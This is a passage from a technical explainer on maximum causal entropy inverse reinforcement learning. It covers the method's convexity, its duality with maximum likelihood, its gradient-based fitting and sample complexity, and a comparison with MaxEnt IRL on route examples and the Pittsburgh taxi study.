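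Gleave and Toyer's variables are the separate probabilities π_t(a | s), and the problem is not convex in them. In a convex problem, every point between two permitted solutions is also permitted. Suppose that hikers must keep going at two successive huts to reach a summit, and do so with probability x at the first and y at the second. A feature that marks the summit has the expected value xy. If a quarter of the recorded hikers reached the summit, then x = 1, y = 0.25 and x = 0.25, y = 1 both match the record. The point halfway between them, x = y = 0.625, gives about 0.39 and does not match. Anahtarci and colleagues trace the non-convexity to this feature-matching constraint.

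Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probabilities

P(A‖S) = Π_t π_t(a_t | s_t),

with one number for each complete sequence of actions paired with a complete sequence of states. The product xy is now a single variable. Feature expectations are sums of these variables multiplied by known transition probabilities, so the matching constraint is linear. The rule that later states cannot influence earlier actions is linear as well, and the causal entropy is concave in these variables. Their statement of the problem invites the confusion, since it lists the step-by-step probabilities under the maximisation, while the proof relies on convexity in the products.

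The number of such products grows exponentially with the horizon. A more compact choice is the *occupancy measure* ν_t(s, a), the probability of being in state s at time t and taking action a. In these variables the feature expectations are Σ_t Σ_{s,a} ν_t(s, a)φ(s, a), which is linear. The dynamics impose a flow condition, also linear, that as much probability must enter each state as leaves it:

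Σ_{a′} ν_{t+1}(s′, a′) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ν_t(s, a).

Dividing ν_t(s, a) by its sum over actions recovers the policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and Anahtarci and colleagues therefore optimise over occupancy measures instead of policies, which makes the problem convex. For long-run average rewards, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* proves that the permitted policies and the permitted occupancy measures correspond one to one, and that each matching pair has the same entropy.

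Gleave and Toyer's derivation also holds without changing variables. For any θ, let g(θ) be the largest value of Λ(π, θ) over all policies. A policy that matches the features has no penalty, so its Λ equals its entropy, which is therefore at most g(θ). If the soft Bellman policy for some θ matches the features, its entropy equals g(θ), so no other matching policy can have higher entropy. This argument does not rely on convexity in π. Finding that θ is still a convex problem, because g is a maximum of functions that are linear in θ.

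Such a θ may not exist. Ziebart and colleagues require that some policy can achieve the target averages and that the solution gives every action a positive probability. If all ten recordings were of shortcuts and eight ended at the hazard, no policy could match those averages, because even always taking the shortcut leads to the hazard only half the time. If nobody had taken the shortcut, a matching policy would exist, but the gap between the two weights would have to be infinite. Allowing a small mismatch in the averages deals with both cases.

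### The worst-case guarantee

Ziebart and colleagues justify causal entropy with a theorem about prediction, which extends a 2003 result by the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid. The theorem concerns a game in which a forecaster announces a probability for every action in every state. An opponent then picks the demonstrator's true policy, which may be any policy with feature expectations μ_D. For each action the demonstrator takes, the forecaster incurs a *log-loss* of −log q, where q is the probability announced for that action. By the theorem, the forecaster minimises the largest possible expected loss by announcing the probabilities given by the maximum causal entropy policy.

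The soft Bellman recursion gives a short proof. The loss at each step is V_t(s_t) − Q_t(s_t, a_t). Write out Q as the reward plus the average value of the next state, and add up the steps. On average, each later value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total expected loss is

E[V₀(s₀)] − θ·μ_D.

This expected log-loss is the same for every policy the opponent may pick, since all of them have feature expectations μ_D, and it equals the entropy of the maximum causal entropy policy. A forecaster who announces anything else can do worse, because the opponent can pick the maximum causal entropy policy as the truth, and no forecast has a lower expected log-loss than the true probabilities.

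At the two doors at the goal, a forecaster who gives each door probability 1/2 has a log loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every traveller who arrives, however the travellers divide. A forecaster who gives the left door probability 0.9 has a loss of only 0.105 per traveller if everyone goes left, but 2.303 if everyone goes right.

The guarantee covers only predicted actions, so a forecaster can have the lowest worst-case loss even when its weights θ are nothing like what the demonstrator cared about. The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics are right, the feature averages are exact, and the forecasts are for the environment in which the demonstrator acted. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that small samples give only approximate averages, and suggest penalising large weights as a remedy.

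Even when all the assumptions hold, the smallest worst-case loss can be large. With no features, the theorem's forecast is close to even odds on everything. That is the safest forecast for someone who knows nothing, but it may predict people's behaviour badly. A forecaster with good reason to expect most people to use the left door would do better on average by giving that door higher odds.

### What goes wrong without causality

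There are two ways to use ordinary entropy when outcomes are uncertain. The milder way keeps the true dynamics but maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory, including the transitions. In the two-route example, this adds log 2 to the value of the shortcut because its outcome is a coin toss. Osa and colleagues call this term "bonus entropy" and note that it draws the learned policy towards unpredictable parts of the environment. The method can still reproduce the 90%, but only with weights that cancel the bonus. The gap θ_g − θ_h is then 2 log 18 = 5.78, compared with 2 log 9 = 4.39 for causal entropy, so the observer would overestimate how much the travellers feared the hazard.

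MaxEnt IRL does something more drastic. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 took the exponential of each trajectory's reward and multiplied it by the transition probabilities along the way:

p(τ) ∝ exp(θ·φ(τ)) Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where φ(τ) is the trajectory's feature total. The three trajectories in the example then have these weights:

| Trajectory | Weight before normalising |
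|---|---|
| Safe route, goal | e^{θ_g} |
| Shortcut, goal | ½ e^{θ_g} |
| Shortcut, hazard | ½ e^{θ_h} |

The probability of the safe route is

e^{θ_g} / (1.5 e^{θ_g} + 0.5 e^{θ_h}).

The second term in the denominator cannot fall below zero, however bad the hazard is, so this probability cannot exceed 2/3. Therefore, no choice of weights can reproduce the behaviour of travellers who take the safe route nine times in ten.

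This happens because the model weights the shortcut's trajectories by their outcomes, giving ½ e^{θ_g} to those that reach the goal and ½ e^{θ_h} to those that reach the hazard. As the hazard gets worse, the model therefore assigns it a lower probability, although the true probability of reaching it by the shortcut is always 1/2.

| θ_g − θ_h | Safe route, causal entropy | Safe route, MaxEnt IRL | Shortcut reaches the goal, MaxEnt IRL |
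|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.638 | 0.881 |
| 4.39 | 0.900 | 0.664 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.667 | 0.99995 |

In effect, the model lets the traveller choose a lucky outcome. Ziebart and colleagues explained the mechanism in 2010. The trajectory model replaces the average value of the next state, E[V(s′)], with

log Σ_{s′} exp(V(s′) + log P(s′ | s, a)).

This is the same log-sum-exp that the recursion uses for actions, applied here to chance outcomes. It is as if the agent could choose the next state, with its reward reduced by −log P. For a lucky coin toss, the reduction is log 2, about 0.69. The shortcut can therefore never be worth less than θ_g − 0.69, and the model can favour the safe route by at most two to one. With Gleave and Toyer's rewards of 1 for the goal and −100 for the bad outcome, one traveller in three would still take the shortcut.

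This formula is the approximate form of MaxEnt IRL, but the exact form does only slightly better in the two-route example. The exact form averages over every possible set of chance outcomes and, for each set, models a traveller who knows those outcomes before setting out. If the toss will be lucky, both routes lead to the goal and the traveller picks each with probability 1/2. If it will be unlucky, a traveller who dreads the hazard always takes the safe route. The average probability of taking the safe route therefore cannot exceed 3/4.

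The approximation also undermines the feature-matching guarantee. A trajectory model fitted to the recorded averages, 95% goal and 5% hazard, matches them exactly, but it does so by putting 63.3% of travellers on the safe route and giving the shortcut only a 13.6% chance of leading to the hazard. A machine that followed those route probabilities in the real environment would meet the hazard on 18.3% of its journeys, more than three times as often as the people it learned from.

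Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the trajectory model. They call the original argument for it heuristic and replace it with a rigorous one: among all distributions over trajectories with the right feature averages, the model is the closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the weights that the dynamics alone would give. They also found that the published algorithms compute this model only approximately, and that an exact algorithm recovers rewards better. But their derivation also shows that the model departs from the dynamics whenever that helps to match the features. They suggest that the resulting distribution can be read as a policy, but it can require a fair coin to land on the lucky side 86% of the time, which no policy can achieve. MCEIRL holds the dynamics fixed and adjusts only how actions are chosen.

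Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2010 on a simulated game of pursuit. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences about sharing a square with the others. An attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent, so chance mattered a good deal. The models learned from five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted better, which they attributed to the ordinary-entropy model's option of ignoring chance at a penalty. The agents followed optimal policies for randomly drawn planning horizons, so the data did not simply come from the causal model's own choice rule.

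### When the two methods agree

If every action has only one possible outcome, the state-transition entropy is zero, and maximising trajectory entropy is the same as maximising causal entropy. The probabilities agree too. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is the sum of Q_t(s_t, a_t) − V_t(s_t) over its steps. With a single possible next state, Q_t(s_t, a_t) is r(s_t, a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}), and all the soft values cancel except the one at the start:

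p(τ) = exp(Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)) / exp V₀(s₀).

This is the MaxEnt IRL distribution, with exp V₀(s₀) as the normalising constant.

When outcomes are uncertain, the cancellation is incomplete. At each step, the logarithm keeps an extra term E[V_{t+1}(s′)] − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}), the value the demonstrator could expect minus the value of the state actually reached. A lucky trajectory has a high total reward, and this term, which MaxEnt IRL omits, subtracts the part due to luck.

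The 2008 taxi study could therefore safely maximise ordinary entropy, because on its map of more than 300,000 Pittsburgh road segments, a driver who turned into a street was certain to arrive in it.

Whole-trajectory entropy is also a problem when the horizon is infinite, even if the environment is deterministic. Anahtarci and colleagues point out that the distribution over complete paths is then ill-defined. Causal entropy is a sum over steps, so a discount factor below 1 keeps it finite.

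### Generalised causal entropy

Causal entropy gives uncertainty equal weight in every state, which can produce odd results when options overlap. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three equally good paths, two of which share almost their entire length. MCEIRL gives each path probability 1/3. They argue that travellers would hardly see the two overlapping paths as different, so the probabilities should be near 1/2 for the separate path and 1/4 for each overlapping path.

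In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used a similar map to argue the opposite. They criticised a rival model for giving three equally good paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, partly because the split would change on the return journey. The better answer depends on how different the paths are. Giving each path 1/3 makes sense if they are separate roads that share a first junction, but not if two of them are lanes of the same road.

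Mai and colleagues let the data decide by giving each state its own temperature w(s). The soft value becomes

V(s) = w(s) log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/w(s)).

When the temperature w(s) is 1 in every state, this is ordinary MCEIRL. As w(s) approaches zero, a duplicate option adds less and less to the soft value. The method learns the temperatures along with the reward, using features such as how much the paths through a state overlap. On taxi trajectories and a grid world, it recovered rewards and paths better than the standard models.

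They also proved a worst-case theorem for their generalised entropy, in which the forecaster's loss changes to match the new entropy. Such a guarantee therefore exists for a whole family of entropies, and it is a reason to prefer the standard entropy only if one has already chosen to measure predictions by log-loss.

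## How are the reward weights fitted by maximum likelihood?

For any weights θ, the soft Bellman recursion gives the probability of each action in each state. MCEIRL fits the weights by *maximum likelihood*, meaning it chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. With enough recordings, the fitted policy is the maximum causal entropy policy that matches the demonstrators' feature expectations, but maximum likelihood and feature matching can give very different weights when there are few recordings.

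### The log-likelihood of the demonstrations

The logarithm of a demonstration's probability splits, as before, into a term for the starting state, terms for the demonstrator's choices and terms for the transitions. Only the choice terms contain θ. The others are the same whatever the demonstrator wanted, so they add a constant and cannot change which θ is best. For N demonstrations, with s_{i,t} and a_{i,t} as the state and action at time t in demonstration i, MCEIRL therefore maximises

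L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t log π_t(a_{i,t} | s_{i,t}).

This is also the quantity that behavioural cloning usually maximises, but MCEIRL considers only the policies that some reward θ·φ(s, a) would produce.

The dynamics still affect the fit through the values of the actions, and if they are unknown, the transition terms don't drop out either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) jointly estimates the reward, the true dynamics, and the dynamics that the demonstrator believes in. The demonstrator's beliefs affect the likelihood through the policy, while the true dynamics affect it through the transition terms. In the paper's tests on a synthetic problem and a transfer task, joint estimation gave more accurate rewards and needed fewer demonstrations.

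### The gradient

To improve θ step by step, we need to know how L changes with each weight. Since log π_t(a | s) is Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s), the calculation starts with the soft values. Differentiating the recursion gives

∇V_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a | s) ∇Q_t(s, a)

∇Q_t(s, a) = φ(s, a) + E[∇V_{t+1}(s′)].

These are the equations for an expected total, with features in place of rewards. So ∇V_t(s) is the average feature total that a demonstrator with weights θ would collect from time t on, starting in state s. Call it μ_t(s). The gradient for a single recorded choice is then

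∇ log π_t(a | s) = φ(s, a) + E[μ_{t+1}(s′)] − μ_t(s).

For each recorded action, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the feature totals expected under the model after that action, minus the totals expected before the choice. If a driver turns onto a road that leads to more motorway miles than expected before the turn, the weight on motorway miles goes up.

Now add up the steps of each demonstration and average over demonstrations. Suppose for the moment that the recorded next states occur in exactly the proportions that the dynamics give. The term E[μ_{t+1}(s′)] from one step then cancels the term −μ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) from the next, and nearly everything disappears:

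∇L(θ) = μ_D − μ(π_θ).

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature expectations minus the predicted ones. It is zero at the best θ, so the fitted policy matches the demonstrators' feature expectations.

L itself is minus the expected log-loss from the worst-case guarantee, so the same cancellation gives

L(θ) = θ·μ_D − E[V₀(s₀)] = −g(θ),

where g(θ) is again the largest value of the Lagrangian for the weights θ. Minimising g is called the *dual* of the entropy problem. Gleave and Toyer prove the link by comparing gradients: each step up the likelihood is a step down g. The multipliers of the entropy problem and the maximum-likelihood weights are therefore the same numbers. The likelihood also makes sense for a reward that is not linear, with the derivative of the reward in place of φ, but the argument from entropy then no longer applies.

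### The algorithm

Ziebart and colleagues gave the procedure in 2010, and most later versions keep its structure:

1. Average the feature totals of the recorded demonstrations to get μ_D, and choose starting weights, for example θ = 0.
2. In the backward pass, run the soft Bellman recursion from the last step to the first. This gives the policy π_t for the current θ.
3. In the forward pass, start from the probabilities ρ₀(s) of the starting states. At each time, compute ν_t(s, a) = ρ_t(s)π_t(a | s) and then ρ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a)ν_t(s, a). Adding up ν_t(s, a)φ(s, a) over all times, states and actions gives μ(π_θ).
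4. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α[μ_D − μ(π_θ)], where α is the step size.
5. Go back to the backward pass, unless the gradient is close enough to zero.

Each pass handles every combination of time, state, action and next state once, which takes about T·|S|²·|A| multiplications for |S| states and |A| actions. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, that is 200 million. If each action can lead to at most five states, as on a grid, the count falls to at most a million. The number of demonstrations doesn't affect the amount of computation per iteration, because they enter only through μ_D.

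When demonstrations differ in length, the shorter ones can be padded. In the two-route example, the "journey over" state pads the shorter journeys so that every episode has three actions. Snoswell and colleagues use a padding trick for the older MaxEnt IRL, which reduces its running time from quadratic to linear in the length of the longest demonstration.

Gleave and Toyer do not specify a stopping rule. The software library imitation includes a version of MCEIRL for small problems with a finite horizon. It stops when the expected number of visits to each state is within 0.001 of the demonstrators' number, when the length of the gradient falls below 0.0001, or after 1,000 iterations. By default it adjusts the weights with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

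### Fitting the two-route example

The recorded travellers' feature expectations are μ_D = (0.95, 0.05). At θ = (0, 0) the model divides travellers evenly between the routes. It predicts that 75% reach the goal and 25% meet the hazard, so the gradient is

(0.95, 0.05) − (0.75, 0.25) = (0.20, −0.20).

A step of size 1 gives θ = (0.20, −0.20). The safe route is now worth 0.20 more than the shortcut, and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Further steps of the same size give:

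| Steps taken | θ_g | θ_h | Probability of the safe route | Predicted share at the goal | Gradient for θ_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.200 | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.784 | −0.784 | 0.687 | 0.843 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 1.220 | −1.220 | 0.772 | 0.886 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 1.672 | −1.672 | 0.842 | 0.921 | 0.029 |
| Limit | 2.197 | −2.197 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0 |

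The difference θ_g − θ_h converges to 2 log 9 ≈ 4.39. The average log-likelihood per journey rises from −0.693 to −0.325, which is the negative of the fitted policy's causal entropy, as duality implies.

The two weights have opposite signs only because the fit started at zero. Every journey ends at either the goal or the hazard, so the two components of the gradient always add up to zero and θ_g + θ_h never changes. A fit that started at (5, 5) would end at about (7.2, 2.8), with the same difference between the weights and the same policy.

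Near the solution, each step of size 1 removes only 4.5% of the remaining error, and it takes about a hundred steps to bring the safe-route probability within 0.001 of 0.9. With steps of size 10, it takes six. Steps of size 100 never converge, because near the solution each one overshoots and leaves an error 3.5 times as large in the opposite direction. Methods that estimate the curvature of the likelihood avoid most of this trial and error over step size. Snoswell and colleagues used one of them, L-BFGS-B, in their experiments.

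### Lucky and unlucky demonstrators

The simple gradient relies on the recorded outcomes matching the dynamics. Suppose there are only ten recordings, nine of the safe route and one of the shortcut. The single shortcut recording ends at either the goal or the hazard, so it can't match dynamics that give each outcome a probability of one half.

| Where the one risk-taker ended | Recorded averages (goal, hazard) | θ_g − θ_h from matching raw counts | θ_g − θ_h from the exact likelihood |
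|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Goal | (1, 0) | No finite value | 4.39 |

If the risk-taker met the hazard, 10% of travellers must reach it in a model that matches the raw averages. Since the shortcut leads to the hazard half the time, 20% must take the shortcut, which gives θ_g − θ_h = 2 log 4 ≈ 2.77. If the risk-taker avoided the hazard, no travellers can reach it in the model, so none can take the shortcut, and θ_g − θ_h grows without limit. The travellers made the same choices in both cases, and only the random outcome after the last decision differed.

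The exact likelihood does not have this problem, because it contains the probabilities of the actions and not those of the outcomes. Shah and colleagues derive its gradient in an appendix. For one demonstration, it is

Σ_t φ(s_t, a_t) − μ₀(s₀) + Σ_t (E[μ_{t+1}(s′)] − μ_{t+1}(s_{t+1})).

The first two terms are the simple gradient, except that the prediction starts from the recorded starting state instead of averaging over possible ones. The last sum corrects for luck. At each step, it subtracts the features the demonstrator could expect from the state actually reached and adds the average of that expectation over all the states that might have followed.

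In the example, the correction applies only to the risk-taker. The expected features are (0.5, 0.5) before the toss and (0, 1) once the traveller is at the hazard. Subtracting the second from the first gives a correction of (0.5, −0.5), or (0.05, −0.05) when averaged over ten travellers. Adding this to the recorded averages (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.95, 0.05). If the risk-taker is lucky instead, the correction has the opposite sign and changes the recorded averages from (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.05). The fit therefore ends at 4.39 in both cases.

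Here the correction is a fixed number because the travellers have no choices left after the toss. In general μ_{t+1} depends on the policy, so a program has to recompute the correction at every iteration. The direct way to do this is to store μ_t(s) for every time and state, which requires one more backward calculation for each feature.

Shah and colleagues needed the exact gradient because their method infers preferences from a single observed state, such as a room with an unbroken vase. The method reconstructs the pasts that could have led to that state and computes a gradient for each one, so chance outcomes within a single past do not average out.

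The correction matters less when there are many demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation is not valid for a finite sample, but call it a reasonable approximation in that case. Suppose 900 travellers take the safe route and 100 take the shortcut. The number who meet the hazard will typically be between 45 and 55, and matching raw counts then gives a difference between 4.18 and 4.63. That may be accurate enough, but the accuracy depends on how often people took the risky action. With only two shortcuts in a thousand journeys, the estimate would depend on luck almost as much as it did with the ten journeys above.

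### Is the likelihood concave?

If L is concave, a method that keeps going uphill with suitable steps approaches the highest value there is. Whether it is concave depends on the same cancellation. Written out in full, L is an average of sums of

θ·φ(s_t, a_t) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)] − V_t(s_t).

Soft values are convex functions of θ, so the terms with a minus sign in the log-likelihood are concave, but those with a plus sign are convex and could make the whole function non-concave. With deterministic dynamics, all the soft values cancel except the one at the start, as they did in the comparison with MaxEnt IRL. The log-likelihood is then θ times the recorded features minus that one soft value, so it is concave. It is also concave under uncertain dynamics if the recorded next states after every action occur in proportion to their transition probabilities.

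Otherwise there is no guarantee. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a counterexample with two states and two decisions. In terms of rooms and buttons, a person in room x can choose action a, which always leads to room y, or action b, which leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each. The person then either presses a button, worth θ_x in room x and θ_y in room y, or does nothing, which is worth 0. The record contains only one episode, in which the person chose b, arrived in y and pressed the button.

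| θ_x | θ_y | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −1.292 |
| −1 | 3 | −1.643 |
| −4 | 2 | −1.480 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two but fits worse than both, so the likelihood is not concave. This happens because the value of room x counts in favour of action b, which could have led there, but the person never entered room x, so no later term cancels that value. If the record also held a second episode in which action b led to room x, the outcomes of b would appear in the right proportions and the likelihood would be concave.

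The log-likelihood in the two-route example is concave despite the coin toss. Only one action is available after the toss, so the soft values there are linear in the weights and preserve concavity.

This example shows that two earlier claims need qualifying. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues concluded from convexity that standard gradient methods converge to the maximum-likelihood weights. These methods reach the minimum of g when one exists, but when outcomes are uncertain and the record is finite, that minimum may not maximise the likelihood. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) calls the likelihood problem concave for linear rewards because of its duality with maximum entropy. This holds for the average over everything the demonstrator might do, but not for every finite record.

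Matching raw counts is a convex problem that can be solved reliably, but chance outcomes in the demonstrations affect the estimate. Using the exact likelihood removes that effect, but the likelihood may be hard to maximise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can have both advantages when outcomes are uncertain. A reasonable compromise is to match the raw counts first and use the result as the starting point for maximising the exact likelihood, although this may still reach only a local maximum.

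### When all the demonstrators agree

Even a concave likelihood may have no maximum. If all ten travellers take the safe route, no finite set of weights maximizes the likelihood. The program then stops only because it reaches its tolerance or its iteration limit, so the size of the weights it reports depends on those settings.

The usual remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. One common choice is to maximise

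L(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient becomes μ_D − μ(π_θ) − λθ, so the fit stops where the remaining mismatch in each feature equals λ times its weight. When all ten travellers take the safe route, the results are:

| λ | θ_g − θ_h | Probability of the safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.36 | 0.765 |
| 0.01 | 5.64 | 0.944 |
| 0.001 | 9.33 | 0.991 |

The record supports the sign of the difference, but its size comes from λ. The penalty also changes fits that did not need it. For the original record, in which nine in ten demonstrations take the safe route, λ = 0.01 reduces the difference from 4.39 to 3.68 and the safe-route probability from 0.900 to 0.863.

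Penalties like this have a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before seeing the record, we believe each weight follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The penalised fit with λ = 1/(Nσ²) then gives the most probable weights after N demonstrations. For ten travellers, λ = 0.01 corresponds to a variance of 10. As N grows, λ shrinks and the record outweighs the prior. Shah and colleagues used a normal prior in this way.

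Another approach is to let each predicted average differ from the recorded one by up to ε, which adds a penalty of ε Σ_j |θ_j| to the dual. Ziebart and colleagues took this approach from Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire's work on ordinary maximum entropy. Its advantage is that ε is in the same units as the features, so someone who thinks the recorded share at the goal could be off by 5 percentage points sets ε = 0.05. For the ten cautious travellers, the policy with the highest causal entropy within that tolerance takes the safe route with probability 0.9, and θ_g − θ_h is again 4.39.

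### Discounted and infinite horizons

With a discount factor γ below 1, the recursion becomes Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′)], and step t has weight γ^t in both the feature totals and the causal entropy. To preserve the link between likelihood and entropy, Gleave and Toyer replace the likelihood with a *discounted likelihood*, which also weights the log probability of the action at step t by γ^t. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) uses the same weighting. The gradient is still the demonstrated feature totals minus the predicted ones, both discounted.

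This weighting is hard to justify statistically. With γ = 0.9, the choice at step 20 counts only 12% as much as the choice at step 0, although the demonstrator is assumed to follow the same exponential rule at both. Discounted likelihoods are also not true probabilities, as Gleave and Toyer note, since they do not add up to 1. Herman and colleagues keep the ordinary likelihood and give every choice equal weight. The terms then no longer cancel, so they have to compute how each action's value changes with each parameter. Doing this directly requires solving a linear system, which takes time proportional to (|S|·|A|)³ for each parameter. An iterative method takes time proportional to (|S|·|A|)² per sweep, and it can start from the result for the previous weights, which are usually close to the current ones.

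Discounting also makes infinite horizons possible, and Herman and colleagues build on a 2014 extension of MCEIRL by Michael Bloem and Nicholas Bambos that covers them. With no last step, there is no place for a backward pass to begin. But the demonstrator always has the same endless future ahead, so the values and the policy no longer depend on time, and the recursion becomes a pair of equations to solve:

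Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

Bloem and Bambos proved that repeating the update from any starting values converges to the unique solution. Log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes up to 44 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and up to 459 when γ = 0.99.

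This convergence argument fails at γ = 1. For a process that runs indefinitely, one can instead use the average reward per step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* develops this version for large populations and credits the 2023 single-agent version to Wu and colleagues. The paper assumes that the influence of the starting state fades under every policy. For linear rewards, the dual problem is then convex, and gradient descent with a constant step size converges.

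For more flexible rewards, the same paper uses the soft Bellman equation and needs a replacement for the discount factor. Suppose every action in every state has at least a 10% chance of sending the agent to a state drawn from one fixed distribution. That part of the future is the same whatever the agent does, so we can subtract it from the transition probabilities. The remaining probabilities add to 0.9 and shrink errors as a discount factor of 0.9 would. In two simulations, one of spreading malware and the other of consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'. However, the theory treats the demonstrators' long-run averages as known, so it can't be used to work out how much data to collect.

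### How many demonstrations are enough?

Computing time limits the fitting separately from the amount of data, mainly because every change to the weights requires solving the whole decision problem again. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* uses two-level optimisation methods to avoid solving the problem in full after each change, and bounds how long these methods take.

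As for data, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that earlier guarantees for IRL had errors shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They prove a rate of 1/n for linear rewards. Their measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and the fitted policy's. In large samples, matching raw counts has an average excess divergence of about

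d*/(2n),

where d* is the *effective dimension*. If outcomes are certain and the demonstrator really follows the exponential rule, d* is just the number of weights that the data can determine. A route model with 22 such weights, as many as the taxi study had features, would need about 1,100 recorded routes to bring the divergence down to 0.01. Under those conditions, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

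Uncertain outcomes increase d*, because luck adds noise to the recorded features. In the two-route example, which has one weight difference to estimate, d* is 2.1 for raw counts and 1 for the exact likelihood. Matching raw counts therefore needs about twice as many journeys for the same accuracy. With 1,000 journeys, the typical error in θ_g − θ_h is 0.31 for raw counts and 0.21 for the exact likelihood.

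More careful demonstrators make the weights harder to estimate. If 99% of travellers took the safe route, the typical error of the exact-likelihood estimate after 1,000 journeys would be 0.64, three times the error at 90%, because almost every journey would show the same choice and the estimate would depend on about ten exceptions.

The 1/n rate also holds when no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. The fitted policy then approaches the best one the features allow, which may still be poor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their results are theoretical and that experiments have yet to show how well they apply to practical problems.

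They also compare these results with behavioural cloning, which has a similar guarantee when a short list of features describes the policy. IRL needs less data when a simple reward leads to complicated behaviour, as when a driver who only wants to save time takes a different route from every address. Behavioural cloning needs less data when the behaviour follows a simple rule that no reward built from the chosen features would produce.

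Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two approaches. They first estimate the policy from the recorded actions, then use least squares to find a reward that satisfies the soft Bellman equation for that policy. They prove error bounds for both stages, which depend on the number of demonstrations and the size of the policy class used in the first stage.

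## How well does it work, and how far does it scale?

Researchers evaluate MCEIRL either by checking how well the fitted model predicts demonstrations left out of the fit, or by having a machine act on the learned reward and measuring how much of the demonstrators' true reward it earns. The second test requires knowing the true reward, so researchers usually run it with simulated demonstrators whose reward they wrote themselves. The two measures can disagree, because a model that reproduces a driver's habitual wrong turn predicts the driver more accurately but earns less true reward.

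### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

For their 2008 study of MaxEnt IRL, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles, and the researchers divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, fitted the model to a fifth of the rest, and tested it on the other 7,403 trips.

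The 22 features cover road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn. MaxEnt IRL gives the same answer as MCEIRL here because the outcome of every turn is certain. Uncertain traffic changes how long a street takes to drive, but not which street comes next.

Each model had to predict a driver's route from the starting point and destination.

| Model | Average share of the distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
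|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make each recorded route score better than the alternatives by a margin, and gives no probabilities. The action-based model uses the choice rule of Bayesian IRL.

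MaxEnt IRL did best on every measure, and the differences were significant at the 1% level. The share of trips it matched was 10 percentage points higher than the fastest-route model's, but only about 2 points higher than the next-best model's. Its log probability was 1.06 higher than the action-based model's, which means it gave a typical route about 2.9 times the probability.

Even so, the model's best prediction differed from the actual route over more than a tenth of the distance on 47% of trips. The features left out traffic, weather and the time of day, which may explain some of these errors. A shortage of data was probably not the main cause, because the fit used about 1,850 trips for 22 weights, and the large-sample estimate d*/(2n) puts the average error from limited data at only about 0.006, measured as a divergence.

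### Better features, and a comparison with copying

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, added some of the missing information to the same taxi data. They first asked the drivers what influenced their routes. On a five-point scale, accidents scored 4.50, construction 4.42 and the time of day 4.31. The researchers then added three kinds of feature:

- reports of accidents, congestion and closures, collected every 15 minutes;
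- separate copies of the road features for different times of day and for weekdays and weekends;
- a marker for each individual road segment, to cover anything the other features missed.

The reward is still linear, but an interstate mile can now have a lower reward in the rush hour than at night. With so many weights, the model could have overfitted to the training routes, so training penalised large weights.

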